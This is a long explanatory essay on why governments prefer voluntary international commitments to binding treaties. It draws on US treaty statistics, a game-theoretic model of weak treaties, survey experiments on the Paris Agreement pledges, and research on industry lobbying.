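# Why governments choose voluntary international commitments over binding treaties

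## What makes an international commitment binding or voluntary

A binding treaty is an agreement between states that creates duties under international law. A voluntary commitment is a declaration, code or pledge that its signatories do not intend to be legally binding. Presidents may sign either kind, and either may run to dozens of articles. If a state breaks a treaty, it has acted unlawfully towards its partners, who may claim reparations or take countermeasures. Breaking a voluntary commitment is still breaking a promise, but international law gives the other signatories no remedy.

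Governments have often chosen voluntary commitments for problems whose worst effects may be many years away, such as climate change, the next pandemic or the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, sometimes when a binding treaty was also available. One political explanation is that leaders get credit as soon as they sign, while binding rules provoke immediate opposition and prevent harm that would occur only after the next election. Testing this explanation requires care with the word "binding", which people use to mean several different things.

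### Legal form, depth and enforcement

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. An agreement's title therefore does not settle its legal form, and a "protocol" or an "accord" may well be a treaty. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a nonbinding agreement as one that international law does not govern. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that works to clarify international law, is drafting guidance on such agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional definition from the Commission's drafting committee: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights,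 obligations or other binding effects under international law. "As such" leaves room for indirect effects, such as when a voluntary text guides the interpretation of a treaty or becomes domestic law once a legislature adopts it.

In American and British practice, whether an agreement is binding depends on what the parties intended, which lawyers infer mainly from its wording. The US State Department advises negotiators of nonbinding texts to avoid "shall" and "agree" and to prefer "should" or "intend to". Negotiators often ignore this advice. Bradley and colleagues found "shall" in 45% of the formal nonbinding agreements they collected, and a termination or withdrawal clause in 65%. Parties can also disagree about whether an agreement is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as nonbinding, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

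Legal form is only one of the properties of an agreement that matter. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) distinguished it from the agreement's substance and from its arrangements for monitoring and punishing breaches. Substance here means depth, or how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Enforcement means the consequences of a breach, such as trade restrictions, lost benefits or public exposure. Depth and enforcement vary by degree, but in Raustiala's view a commitment is either legally binding or not.

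The three properties can come apart. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002 the United States and Russia bound themselves to cut their strategic nuclear weapons, and both legislatures approved it. Yet the White House's own fact sheet described the treaty as codifying reductions that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. It was binding but shallow. (The form still mattered to someone. Bush had first proposed a nonbinding agreement, and Putin held out for a legal one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed.)

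The Basel Accord of 1988 is a voluntary commitment with demanding content. It set capital standards for international banks, but the committee of supervisors that wrote it states that its conclusions "were never intended to" have legal force. National regulators nevertheless wrote the standards into binding rules for their own banks.

Enforcement also varies among both binding and voluntary commitments. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, covers food, housing and health, yet in 2004 lawyers were still debating whether there should be an international mechanism for complaints about breaches. The Kimberley Process is a nonbinding scheme for keeping diamonds that finance armed conflict out of world trade, but the US Congress passed a statute to implement it, which gave it the force of US trade law.

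A treaty may change nothing because it was shallow or because nobody enforced it, so its failure does not necessarily show that the legal form was useless. Raustiala expects states that face especially deep commitments to be the least likely to join, and powerful states to shape the terms to their liking. A treaty may therefore have nearly universal membership because it requires little of the members that matter most.

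### From negotiation to withdrawal

A treaty usually passes through several stages before it binds anyone. Delegates negotiate a text, and governments sign it. For most major treaties, signing signals an intention to join but does not yet oblige the state to carry out the terms. That duty comes with ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a signed treaty as binding, often after its legislature approves. When ratifying, a state may enter reservations, which exclude or modify particular provisions for that state. The treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions set in its text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications.

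In the United States, the President may ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present vote for a resolution of ratification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). Approval can take years. A tax convention with Chile reached the Senate during the 2011–2012 Congress, and senators did not approve it until June 2023. Some agreements that a President signs never enter into force for the United States.

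American presidents can also make "executive agreements", which rest on a statute, an earlier treaty or the President's own constitutional powers and don't need a two-thirds Senate vote. International law treats these as treaties, but American lawyers usually keep the word "treaty" for agreements that go to the Senate, so any count of American treaties depends on the definition used.

A voluntary commitment skips most of the steps needed to make a treaty, so ministers can negotiate a declaration and announce it at the same summit. It is also easier to leave. A state may withdraw from a treaty under its terms or with the other parties' consent, and the Vienna Convention limits withdrawal where the treaty is silent. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) points out that a state can usually end a nonbinding instrument immediately and faces no legal sanction for ignoring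 it.

Voluntary commitments by states also differ from company pledges, which firms often make at a government's invitation. At the same event, for example, governments may sign a declaration on AI safety while developers promise to test their models. The International Law Commission's drafting committee deliberately left private entities out of its definition. US reporting law is broader and can cover nonbinding instruments with foreign entities that are not states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The distinction between state commitments and company pledges matters to the political explanation because a company pledge lets a government announce progress without committing to anything itself, and lets firms help choose the terms.

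### How far American practice has moved

The best data on the shift towards voluntary commitments come from the United States. President Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush's about 12 and Barack Obama's about 5, according to Bradley and colleagues. Donald Trump's first administration sent five in three and a half years, and Joe Biden's sent three in its first two years. The number of executive agreements also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 230 under Bush and 148 under Obama.

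Meanwhile, nonbinding agreements multiplied. No central record of them existed, so the three law professors built one from government websites and freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty agencies, and sued three departments that were slow to answer. They collected over 800 joint statements and communiqués and over 2,400 formal documents, more than 3,000 agreements in all. They compared these with the binding agreements that the State Department had reported to Congress between 1989 and 2016, and found that nonbinding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones by the end of that period.

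Older records are harder to find, so the collection exaggerates the growth in nonbinding agreements. The true total is probably much higher than 3,000, because the Defense Department had identified some 6,000 documents that might qualify and had handed over only several hundred. Interviews support the trend. Nearly all the American officials whom the professors asked said their agencies were relying more on nonbinding agreements, and most of the foreign experts they surveyed reported the same in their own countries, though the respondent from the Netherlands had seen no increase.

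The counts cannot explain why governments choose one form over the other. A memorandum on alcohol and tobacco smuggling counts as much as a pledge on nuclear weapons, and most of the formal agreements concern routine business, with 57% providing for cooperation between regulators and 53% for exchanging information. Few involve the long-term dangers that the political explanation is about. The figures also leave out how often governments rejected a proposed binding treaty, which would be the most useful number. Officials also have procedural reasons for preferring the nonbinding form, and those would produce the same totals without any electoral motive.

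Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report significant nonbinding instruments to Congress alongside binding agreements. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, counted 311 of the two together between October 2023 and March 2025. Hollis notes that 88 of these, or 28%, were nonbinding. But the law covers only nonbinding instruments likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy, plus any that the leaders of two congressional committees ask for, and it exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The State Department also asks offices to reply only when they have a nonbinding instrument to report, so it cannot tell whether an office that doesn't reply had none or failed to report one. The 88 is therefore a minimum for one important category. It cannot be compared with the earlier 3,000 or taken as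 evidence that binding agreements are more common.

The decline in treaties shows no sign of reversing. In August 2026 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page listed only one document for the Congress that began in January 2025, a legal-assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates. The last recorded action on that treaty came six days before Trump's second term began. The list has gaps, so Trump may have sent the Senate treaties that do not appear on it.

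### The political explanation in five premises

Governments have generally moved towards voluntary commitments, but several explanations fit this trend. Breaking the political explanation into the claims it depends on makes it testable.

1. Signing earns a leader credit at once, even if the government does not keep the promise. This would be wrong if voters took no notice of signatures, or if they punished a broken pledge as heavily as they had rewarded the signing.

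2. Binding rules impose early costs on organised firms. These are concentrated costs: they fall on a few parties, each with enough at stake to fight. Industries that campaigned for a treaty would count against the premise. So would a run of cases in which governments avoided binding rules although no organised interest stood to lose.

3. The benefits are late, diffuse and uncertain. A diffuse benefit is spread over so many people that none gains enough to campaign for it. Some treaties may pay off quickly or help an identifiable group, and those cases make a useful check. If governments still preferred pledges there, the timing and spread of the benefits were probably not what stopped them.

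4. Leaders give most weight to what happens before the next election. If they do, presidents who cannot stand again should accept binding rules more readily than those about to face the voters, and commitments should vary with the electoral calendar. Finding neither pattern would be bad news for the premise, though a term-limited president may still care about the party's next candidate.

5. A voluntary commitment keeps most of the credit and avoids most of the cost. There is already some reason for doubt on both halves. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists signalling among the reasons negotiators choose the binding form, and if voters read the signal too, a treaty should earn noticeably more credit than a pledge. As for cost, the Basel standards ended up as binding rules for banks, and majorities in both houses of Congress voted against the Iran deal. The nonbinding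 form let Obama conclude that deal, but it did not spare him the fight.

The premises fit together in a simple comparison. Let C be the credit a leader receives before the next election, K the political cost before it, and B the expected public benefit after it. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight the leader gives to that later benefit. With T for the treaty and V for the voluntary commitment, the leader prefers the voluntary commitment when

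K_T − K_V > (C_T − C_V) + w(B_T − B_V).

The left side is the burden the leader avoids by not binding the country. The right side is the extra credit and the share of the later benefit that the leader gives up. That share shrinks as w falls, so when w is close to zero, the inequality can hold even if the treaty would do the public far more good.

High early costs and a short horizon explain why a leader would avoid a treaty, but not why that leader would make a pledge rather than do nothing. A leader who gives the later benefit almost no weight will pledge only if the immediate credit exceeds the immediate cost (C_V > K_V). By the same comparison, binding treaties should still appear where compliance costs little, where the firms that would pay have little influence, or where voters can expect to feel the benefit before they next vote.

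## What a government gains by signing a commitment it may not keep

The comparison above assumes that a government gets credit for signing, but it doesn't explain why voters would reward a promise that the government may well break. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) offers an answer from game theory, in which doubt about whether a country will comply helps the incumbent win the next election. The paper is about environmental treaties, though Battaglini and Harstad think the idea applies more widely.

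### How a weak treaty separates the parties

In one model, a home country pollutes and a foreign country suffers the damage. The two governments first negotiate a treaty that requires the home country to stop polluting and sets a sanction, s, for failing to do so. The home country then holds an election, and the winner decides whether to comply or take the sanction.

Complying has a net cost for everyone in the home country, so nobody there would stop polluting without a treaty. The cost is lowest for the "green" party and highest for the "brown" party. The median voter is in the middle of the range of opinion, between the two parties, and decides a two-party election. A party in office complies only if the sanction for not complying exceeds the party's cost of complying.

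A treaty is strong if its sanction is larger than the brown party's cost of complying, because both parties would then comply. It is ineffective if the sanction is smaller than even the green party's cost, because neither would comply. A weak treaty has a sanction between the two costs, so only the green party would comply.

With a strong treaty or no treaty, both parties would do the same thing in office, so the median voter has no reason to prefer either on this issue. Under a weak treaty the parties would behave differently, and the incumbent can pick the sanction that makes the median voter prefer the incumbent's behaviour.

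A green incumbent wants a heavy sanction, just below the level that would make the brown party comply. The median voter would rather comply than bear that sanction, and so favors the green party, the only one that will comply. A brown incumbent wants a light sanction, just enough to make the green party comply. The median voter would rather bear that sanction than comply, and so favors the brown party, the only one that won't comply. Battaglini said of the green case, in a Cornell University release carried by Newswise, that "if you're not re-elected, it won't be pursued by the challenger."

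In the model, whether a weak treaty is worth signing depends on the office rent, the value a politician places on holding office apart from any policy. An incumbent with no office rent, or one whose chances of staying in office the treaty cannot affect, never does better with a weak treaty than with the better of the other two options, a strong treaty or none. Politicians in the model therefore choose weak treaties only to improve their chances of staying in office.

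### An example with numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs the green party 1, the median voter 2 and the brown party 3. Each party starts with an even chance of winning, and its chance rises by 0.2 for every unit by which the median voter would be better off with it in power. Battaglini and Harstad assume that when the sanction exactly equals a party's cost of complying, a green party complies and a brown party does not.

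| Sanction | Green party in office | Brown party in office | Median voter's gain from a green win | Green party's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Takes the sanction | Takes the sanction | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Complies (voter loses 2) | Takes the sanction (voter loses 1) | −1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Complies (voter loses 2) | Takes the sanction (voter loses 2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Complies (voter loses 2) | Takes the sanction (voter loses 3) | +1 | 0.7 |
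| Above 3 | Complies | Complies | 0 | 0.5 |

A green incumbent is therefore most likely to win the election with a sanction of 3, which gives it a 0.7 chance. A brown incumbent is most likely to win with a sanction of 1, which gives the green party a 0.3 chance and the brown party 0.7.

The incumbent still has to weigh the better odds against a worse treaty. In the model the two governments can compensate each other with side payments, so they choose the sanction that gives them the largest combined payoff. Let the foreign country gain 4 if the home country complies, let imposing the sanction cost the foreign country nothing, and call the office rent R. For a green incumbent and its foreign partner, the combined payoffs are:

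Strong treaty: (4 − 1) + 0.5R = 3 + 0.5R

Weak treaty: 0.7 × (4 − 1 + R) − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 + 0.7R

Under the strong treaty, the home country certainly complies and the incumbent has an even chance of keeping office. Under the weak treaty, the home country complies and the incumbent is re-elected with probability 0.7, and a brown government incurs a sanction of 3 with probability 0.3. The weak treaty is better for the two governments once R exceeds 9. A brown incumbent gets 1 + 0.5R from the strong treaty and 0.7R − 0.4 from the weak one, so it prefers the weak treaty once R exceeds 7.

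This is bad for the public. If we add the foreign country's benefit to the median voter's losses, the strong treaty is worth 2. The green incumbent's weak treaty is worth 0.5, and the brown incumbent's is worth −0.1, slightly worse than no treaty.

An incumbent may also sign a treaty when having no treaty would be best. Suppose the foreign country would gain only 1 from compliance and the median voter would lose 2. A green incumbent will still sign a weak treaty if the office rent exceeds 4.5. Economists had long been puzzled that countries sign so many environmental agreements when each would do better to let the others make the effort. Battaglini and Harstad find it stranger that governments bother to negotiate so many agreements that they don't enforce.

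The office rent required depends heavily on the electorate. If voters were half as attentive to the treaty, so that each unit of advantage added only 0.1, the green incumbent's threshold would rise from 9 to 24. If the parties were further apart, with compliance costing the brown party 4, the green incumbent could set a sanction of 4 and win with probability 0.9, and the threshold would fall to 1.75. If each unit of sanction also cost the foreign country a unit, as a trade restriction might, the threshold would rise from 9 to 13.5. The model therefore predicts weak treaties mainly where the parties are far apart and voters follow the treaty closely. This prediction fits poorly with the routine agreements between regulators that fill the American records, since few voters have heard of them.

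### Why the promises become overambitious

In a second version of the model, the governments also choose how much pollution the home country must cut. A weak treaty in this version is one under which a green government makes the full cut and a brown government makes only part of it. Green and brown incumbents both promise larger cuts than they would if they did not care about re-election.

The incumbent expects that the other party may fall short, and promises more to make up for it. Suppose the benefit to the foreign country of a further unit of cuts is 5 minus the units already cut, and each unit costs the green party 1. Under a strong treaty, a green incumbent would stop at 4 units, where the extra benefit equals the extra cost. Now suppose the treaty is weak, the green party has a 0.7 chance of winning, and a brown government would cut one unit less than promised. The incumbent then promises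 4.3 units. A green government would deliver 4.3 and a brown one 3.3, so the expected cut is again 4 units.

An incumbent loses no votes by padding its promise. The median voter compares what the two parties would do, so the election depends on the difference between them and the sanction for that difference, and the incumbent can set the overall target freely. The greater the benefits of holding office, the wider the gap between the promise and what a brown government would deliver. If those benefits are large enough and the parties are not too polarised, brown incumbents even promise more than green ones, although the expected cuts are smaller.

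This is a reason to distrust ambitious targets even when no one is lying. The green incumbent in the example intends to keep the promise and will do so if re-elected, but voters who judge the treaty by its headline figure will overestimate what it is likely to achieve.

### Evidence from treaty records

If the model is right, governments that face elections should sign more treaties, and those treaties should achieve less. Battaglini and Harstad tested both predictions in the 2016 working paper by comparing democracies with other countries.

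One study examined whether 151 countries signed each of 31 major environmental treaties from 1976 to 2001 within five years of the treaty's opening for signature. More democratic countries were more likely to sign in every version of the regression, including those that allowed for lasting differences between countries or between treaties. Earlier studies of smaller sets of treaties had found the same.

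I̶t is a modest result for the theory.

Democracies may sign more because their citizens care more about the environment, or because campaign groups are freer to press governments to sign. Every member of a multilateral treaty also faces the same enforcement rules, so a single government can rarely set the sanction to help its own re-election, as the incumbent does in the model.

In their test on emissions, Battaglini and Harstad asked whether a country emitted less carbon dioxide after signing more treaties in the family of the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, and whether the effect differed in democracies. The test covered seven of these treaties and 143 countries between 1960 and 2011. In simple regressions, signing was associated with larger cuts in democracies than elsewhere, which contradicted the theory. They then added country fixed effects, which compare each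 country with itself over time and so remove lasting differences between countries, such as the quality of their courts. With this change, signing had a smaller effect on emissions in democracies, as the theory predicts.

The fixed-effects regressions are the better design, but a finding that changes sign between specifications is fragile. The treaties mostly dealt with sulphur and other air pollutants, so carbon dioxide is an indirect measure of whether they worked. They were also open mainly to European and North American states, so most of the 143 countries could not have signed. Finally, the collapse of communism changed both democracy and emissions in several signatories at once, and fixed effects do not remove a change of that kind.

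Battaglini and Harstad (2020) published their paper under the same title in the *Journal of Political Economy*, and this version still has a section of tests, which they call a "first attempt". Its abstract no longer mentions the working paper's "preliminary evidence" and says only that the theory can "rationalize several puzzles". Two university press releases were less cautious. The University of Chicago's *Sacrificing the climate for reelections* (2019) reported the smaller effect on emissions in democracies without mentioning the regressions that suggested the opposite. Cornell's release gave the same 151 countries and 31 agreements for the test on signing, though Battaglini claimed in it only "some evidence" that democracies' agreements are less effective.

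The records support the prediction that democracies sign more treaties, but they are little help in explaining why. The model is mainly useful for showing that a leader's desire for re-election could by itself produce weak treaties, even without industry lobbying or short-sighted voters.

### Sanctions and legal form

Battaglini and Harstad's model classes treaties as weak or strong by their sanctions, so a weak treaty may still be legally binding. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries, but the only penalty for missing a target was having to make further cuts later. A voluntary commitment backed by trade restrictions would count as strong in the model.

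The published version links the two in one place, where Battaglini and Harstad note that if the only consequence of a breach is a loss of reputation, the severity of that loss would depend on whether the treaty is legally binding. A government could then lower the sanction, s, by choosing a voluntary form. But a lower sanction does not always help an incumbent. In the example above, a green incumbent gains if the voluntary form lowers the sanction from 4 to 3, but gains nothing if it lowers the sanction to 0.5, because then neither party would comply and voters would have no reason to choose between them.

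The model is hard to use as support for the political explanation, because Premise 1 holds that signing earns credit at once even if the government never keeps the promise. In the model, the signature itself earns no credit, and a promise that everyone expects both parties to break wins no votes.

An incumbent can make up for a low sanction by investing in clean technology, which makes compliance cheaper. With no sanction at all, a brown incumbent in the example could pay for enough technology to lower everyone's compliance costs by 1. The green party would then be just willing to comply, the median voter would still prefer not to, and the brown party would again have a 0.7 chance of winning. So even a purely voluntary pledge can make the parties differ on compliance if the government also invests in clean technology. An incumbent seeking a weak treaty would also offset the effect of public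 exposure, which supporters of the Paris Agreement hope will make countries keep their climate pledges. If exposure raised the penalty for a breach by one unit, the incumbent would cut investment by one unit, and compliance would be no more likely than before.

A government that expects to lose power may also sign a binding treaty to tie its successor's hands. Harstad made this argument in slides for the European Association of Environmental and Resource Economists (EAERE, 2025), listing the risk that opponents will reverse a policy among the things that raise the demand for commitment. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) develops a related case, in which politicians who favour the present may join treaties more readily because a treaty constrains later decisions. In the weak-treaty model, too, a green incumbent with an office rent below 9 signs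 the strong treaty to bind the brown party. Above 9, winning the election matters more to the incumbent than binding the brown party.

Spilker and Koubi studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries were less likely to ratify stricter, or "hard", treaties. Their measure of hardness combined precise obligations, monitoring and enforcement, and procedures for settling disputes. Since the study covered only treaties, it cannot show whether governments avoid agreements because they are binding.

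### Whether voters notice the difference

Premise 5 is that a voluntary commitment earns a government most of the credit that a binding treaty would. This can be true only if voters don't notice the difference or don't mind it. The closest evidence comes from survey experiments on the 2015 Paris Agreement. Paris is a treaty, but each member sets its own emissions target, and the agreement provides no legal or economic penalty for missing it.

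Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years. Others read that it had refused to join and made no pledge. Both groups then chose between possible policies. Without a pledge, 64% preferred a 25% cut costing the average household $32 a month to doing nothing, compared with 78% with a pledge. The pledge had a larger effect when the alternative was a 10% cut costing $10 a month, raising support for the 25% cut from 36% to 65%. It raised support among Republicans as well as Democrats, and the share of Republicans who preferred the 25% cut to doing nothing rose from 46% to 66%.

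Tingley and Tomz also told a random part of this sample, but not the rest, that the Paris Agreement has no penalties. This made no difference to the answers. The result is the best available support for the idea that voters don't discount an unenforced promise, but Tingley and Tomz suggest three possible explanations for it. Most people may have assumed the agreement was voluntary anyway, they may think a country should keep its word whatever the consequences, or they may expect a breach to harm the country even without formal penalties.

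The sentence was about enforcement, and legal form might matter even to people who do not care about penalties. The respondents were also judging climate policies, and they did not say whether they thought better of the president for signing, which is the credit that premises 1 and 5 are about.

If voters ignore penalties, the result supports premise 5 but weakens Battaglini and Harstad's model. In that model, the median voter chooses a party by comparing the sanction with the cost of complying. A voter who ignores the sanction cannot respond to an incumbent's careful choice of it. The two accounts of why leaders sign commitments they may not keep therefore rest on different assumptions about voters. Battaglini and Harstad's model assumes that voters pay attention to the terms, while premise 5 assumes that they pay attention mainly to the announcement.

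### Whether voters punish a broken pledge

A government may lose public support for breaking a pledge if voters remember it. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz described to 2,884 Americans a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised a 25% cut in emissions. They varied what the government did next and asked whether respondents approved of its conduct overall.

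Only 17% approved when the government passed no new laws. Approval rose to 64% when it passed laws that would cut emissions by 5%, a fifth of what it had promised, but only to 73% when it kept the promise in full. A government could therefore earn most of the available approval by doing a small part of what it promised. This comes close to supporting premise 5, but the advantage comes from partial action, not from the signature alone.

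Foreign criticism changed this. When respondents also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself, approval of the 5% cut fell from 64% to 42%, while approval of doing nothing and of the full cut barely moved. If other countries criticised only governments that fell short, full compliance would be worth about 30 points of approval over partial compliance, compared with 9 points without criticism. An apology and a promise to do better won back much of the loss, leaving a drop of 8 points instead of 22. (Tingley and Tomz point out that nobody knows how often a government could get away with this.)

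The broken promise explains only part of the low approval for doing nothing. Every respondent in this experiment read that the country had made a pledge, so we can't compare their views with those of people who judged the same inaction without one. The earlier experiment gives a rough idea of the difference. In it, 36% preferred inaction to the 25% cut when the country had made no pledge, compared with 22% when it had. The pledge increased opposition to inaction, but most of the people who objected would have done so without it.

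Both experiments probably overstate how much a leader has to fear from breaking a pledge. The respondents had just read about the pledge and its breach, while many real voters would hear of neither. Tingley and Tomz also expect a breach to affect ratings of particular politicians less than approval of a policy, because voters judge politicians on many other things. The leader who signed may also have left office before anyone can tell whether the country has kept its pledge. The experiments described "the US government" as making and breaking the promise, so the results don't show whether voters would blame the leader who promised too much or the successor who failed to deliver.

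The size of the pledge also affected public support. In a further experiment, Tingley and Tomz varied the pledge and found that 78% supported a 25% cut over doing nothing after a 25% pledge, but only 69% did after a 30% pledge, perhaps because both options then broke the promise. Battaglini and Harstad's model leaves out this drawback of overambitious pledges. A low pledge could do more harm than an overambitious one. After a 10% pledge, only 28% preferred a 25% cut to a 10% cut, compared with 36% when the country had made no pledge. Governments that set their own voluntary targets may therefore reduce public demand for action by choosing easy ones.

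The evidence that leaders earn credit for signing is too thin to support the political explanation. A direct test would tell one group of voters that a promise was a binding treaty and another group that the same promise was a declaration, then ask both what they thought of the leader who signed it. Tingley and Tomz's experiments did not compare the two kinds of promise or ask about the leader. They also covered only one country and one issue, on which many Americans already had firm views. A pledge on pandemics or advanced AI might earn less credit because fewer voters follow the subject. It might also earn more, because fewer voters know enough to ask whether the pledge is binding.

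## Industry opposition now and diffuse benefits later

If voters give a leader almost as much credit for a declaration as for a treaty, the leader's choice depends mostly on the downsides of each. Premises 2 and 3 are that binding rules impose early costs on organised firms, and that the benefits come late and go to people who won't campaign for them. Both premises draw on an older theory of why small groups often beat large ones.

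### Why small groups organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups organise only if they can compel people to join or can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance. When a group wants something that all its members will enjoy whether or not they helped to get it, such as clean air or a tariff on foreign goods, each member does best to free ride on the others' work. One member of a small group may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign, but in a large group nobody does, and one person's contribution makes no visible difference.

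In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who gains.

| | Diffuse benefits | Concentrated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Entrepreneurial politics (pollution limits) | Interest-group politics (labour law) |
| **Diffuse costs** | Majoritarian politics (state pensions) | Client politics (a subsidy for one industry) |

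Premises 2 and 3 put treaties on long-term risks in Wilson's "entrepreneurial" category. He chose that name because such policies need someone to rouse the public on their behalf, as happened when Congress passed car safety and anti-pollution laws over industry's objections. His typology therefore predicts a hard fight, which the firms may lose. In *From a cultural to a distributive issue*, a review of research on climate politics in rich democracies, Schwander and Fischer (2024) agree that policies of this kind tend to meet the strongest resistance. They also report that support rises when governments spread the costs widely or compensate the losers, so leaders can reduce opposition without giving up binding rules.

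### A rule that costs firms now and helps the public later

In a hypothetical case, a rule costs ten firms $1 billion each this year and saves 300 million people a total of $50 billion 30 years from now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that saving is worth $50 billion/1.05³⁰, or about $11.6 billion, today. This exceeds the total cost of $10 billion, so the rule is worth having, but each person gains only about $39 from it, compared with a cost of $1 billion for each firm.

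Suppose that a $50 million campaign could raise or lower the rule's chances by ten percentage points. A campaign against the rule would be worth $100 million to each firm, so any one firm would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. A campaign in favour would be worth about $1.2 billion to the public and would cost 17 cents a person. But no one would gain more than $4 from it, and one person's 17 cents would not affect the result.

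The case for the rule is also fragile. At a discount rate above about 5.5%, its cost exceeds its benefit. If the harm has only an even chance of occurring, the expected benefit falls to $5.8 billion, or $19 a person, and the rule stops being worthwhile once that chance drops below 86%. (This assumes that $50 billion is the loss if the harm does occur. If it is already an average, such as a 5% chance of losing $1 trillion, reducing it again would count the uncertainty twice, and people who dislike risk would pay more than the average to avoid such a loss.)

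A leader with a four-year horizon sees a cost of $10 billion and no benefit. A leader who gives the later benefit a weight of w, as in the comparison of treaties and pledges above, finds the rule attractive only when w exceeds 0.86. This calculation ignores any credit the leader gets for acting.

The government could instead pledge to adopt the rule in eight years, after two more elections, delaying both the costs and the benefits until then.

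| Value today | Rule now | Pledge that everyone expects to be kept | Pledge with an even chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each firm | $1 billion | $677 million | $338 million |
| Benefit to each person | $39 | $26 | $13 |
| Total cost in the next four years | $10 billion | None | None |

Under the pledge, none of the cost falls within the leader's horizon. Firms still have a reason to lobby, since even the doubtful pledge has an expected cost of $338 million for each of them. We should therefore expect some opposition to voluntary commitments, but less than to binding treaties.

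### How money and jobs enter a government's calculation

In *Protection for Sale* (1994), the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled how a government sets tariffs when organised industries offer it campaign contributions that depend on the policy it chooses. The government picks the policy with the highest value of

G = C + aW,

where C is total contributions, W is the welfare of everyone in the country, including the firms' owners, and a is the value the government puts on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Several economists have since built lobbies of this kind into models of environmental treaties, as Battaglini and Harstad note.

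In the example, the rule raises W by about $1.57 billion. To block it, the firms must offer contributions of more than a times that amount. Together they would pay up to $10 billion, so they can block the rule whenever a is below about 6.4. Even a government that valued public welfare six times as highly as its own campaign funds would give in, because the public makes no offer. If citizens were as well organised as the firms, they would pay up to $11.6 billion, and the rule would pass.

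Contributions may sway real governments less than the one in the example. In 1999, Goldberg and Maggi fitted the model to American trade protection and found that the government gave welfare many times more weight than contributions. But W in the example includes benefits 30 years away. A government that counts only the next four years sees welfare fall by $10 billion and rejects the rule even without contributions. In this example, contributions can change a leader's decision only if the leader gives the future at least 86% of its full weight. The short horizon in premise 4 may therefore matter more than contributions.

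The threat of job losses can influence a government even if no firm gives it anything. A company may warn that it will close a plant in a closely fought district, and the workers there know they could lose their jobs. People who would later find work in a replacement industry often don't know that they would benefit. Schwander and Fischer report that workers in high-emission industries are generally more sceptical of climate policy, and that opposition is often strongest in the rural communities that bear the local costs.

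This pattern does not depend on elections. Hafner-Burton and Mildenberger argue in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* that interests tied to fossil fuels can capture policy in autocracies as well as democracies, sometimes to a similar degree.

### Evidence that lobbying weakens commitments

The clearest estimate of the effect of lobbying comes from an American bill, not a treaty. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it.

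Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy*, identified which companies stood to lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill by comparing share prices with betting odds on whether it would pass. If a company's shares fell when the odds rose, investors expected the bill to hurt it. The expected winners spent more on lobbying than the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying had more effect. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago institute where Rode works. Meng and Rode valued the lost 13 percentage points at $60 billion in expected climate damage. They inferred the drop from the spending data using a game-theoretic model, and a different model might give a different answer.

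Evidence on international commitments is less direct. Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2019), in *The domestic politics of international climate commitments*, compared the emissions targets countries set for themselves under the Paris Agreement. They scored each target by how far the world would warm if every country made a similar effort, using whichever standard of fairness was most lenient to that country. Among the 149 countries with full data, extra coal rent (roughly, the profit from mining coal) worth 1% of GDP was associated with a target about 1°C less ambitious. Most countries earn far less than that from coal, and the average was 0.07% of GDP.

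Oil and gas rents had almost no effect on targets in the main analysis. This counts against an explanation based on lobbying, since oil companies are strong lobbyists. Coal may also lower ambition for other reasons, such as lost tax revenue or the expense of replacing it, and the regression cannot separate these from lobbying.

The same study offers some support for the idea that diffuse interests carry little weight. In the 38 countries with survey data, public support for taking on climate policies under the Paris Agreement did not predict how ambitious the target was. This was a weak test, because support was high nearly everywhere. Using a global survey, the economist Heinz Welsch also found no significant relationship between people's willingness to contribute to climate action and the cuts their governments had pledged by the end of 2021. But after accounting for other differences between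 countries, Tørstad and colleagues found that democracies set more ambitious targets, which suggests that the general public has some influence.

Opponents looked weaker in *Does climate advocacy matter?* (2022), a study of national climate laws and the mobilisation of more than 4,000 organisations between 1997 and 2016. Countries passed more climate laws as supporters mobilised. Opponents reduced this effect but could hardly block new laws. The study counted laws without measuring how strict they were, so industry may still have weakened them.

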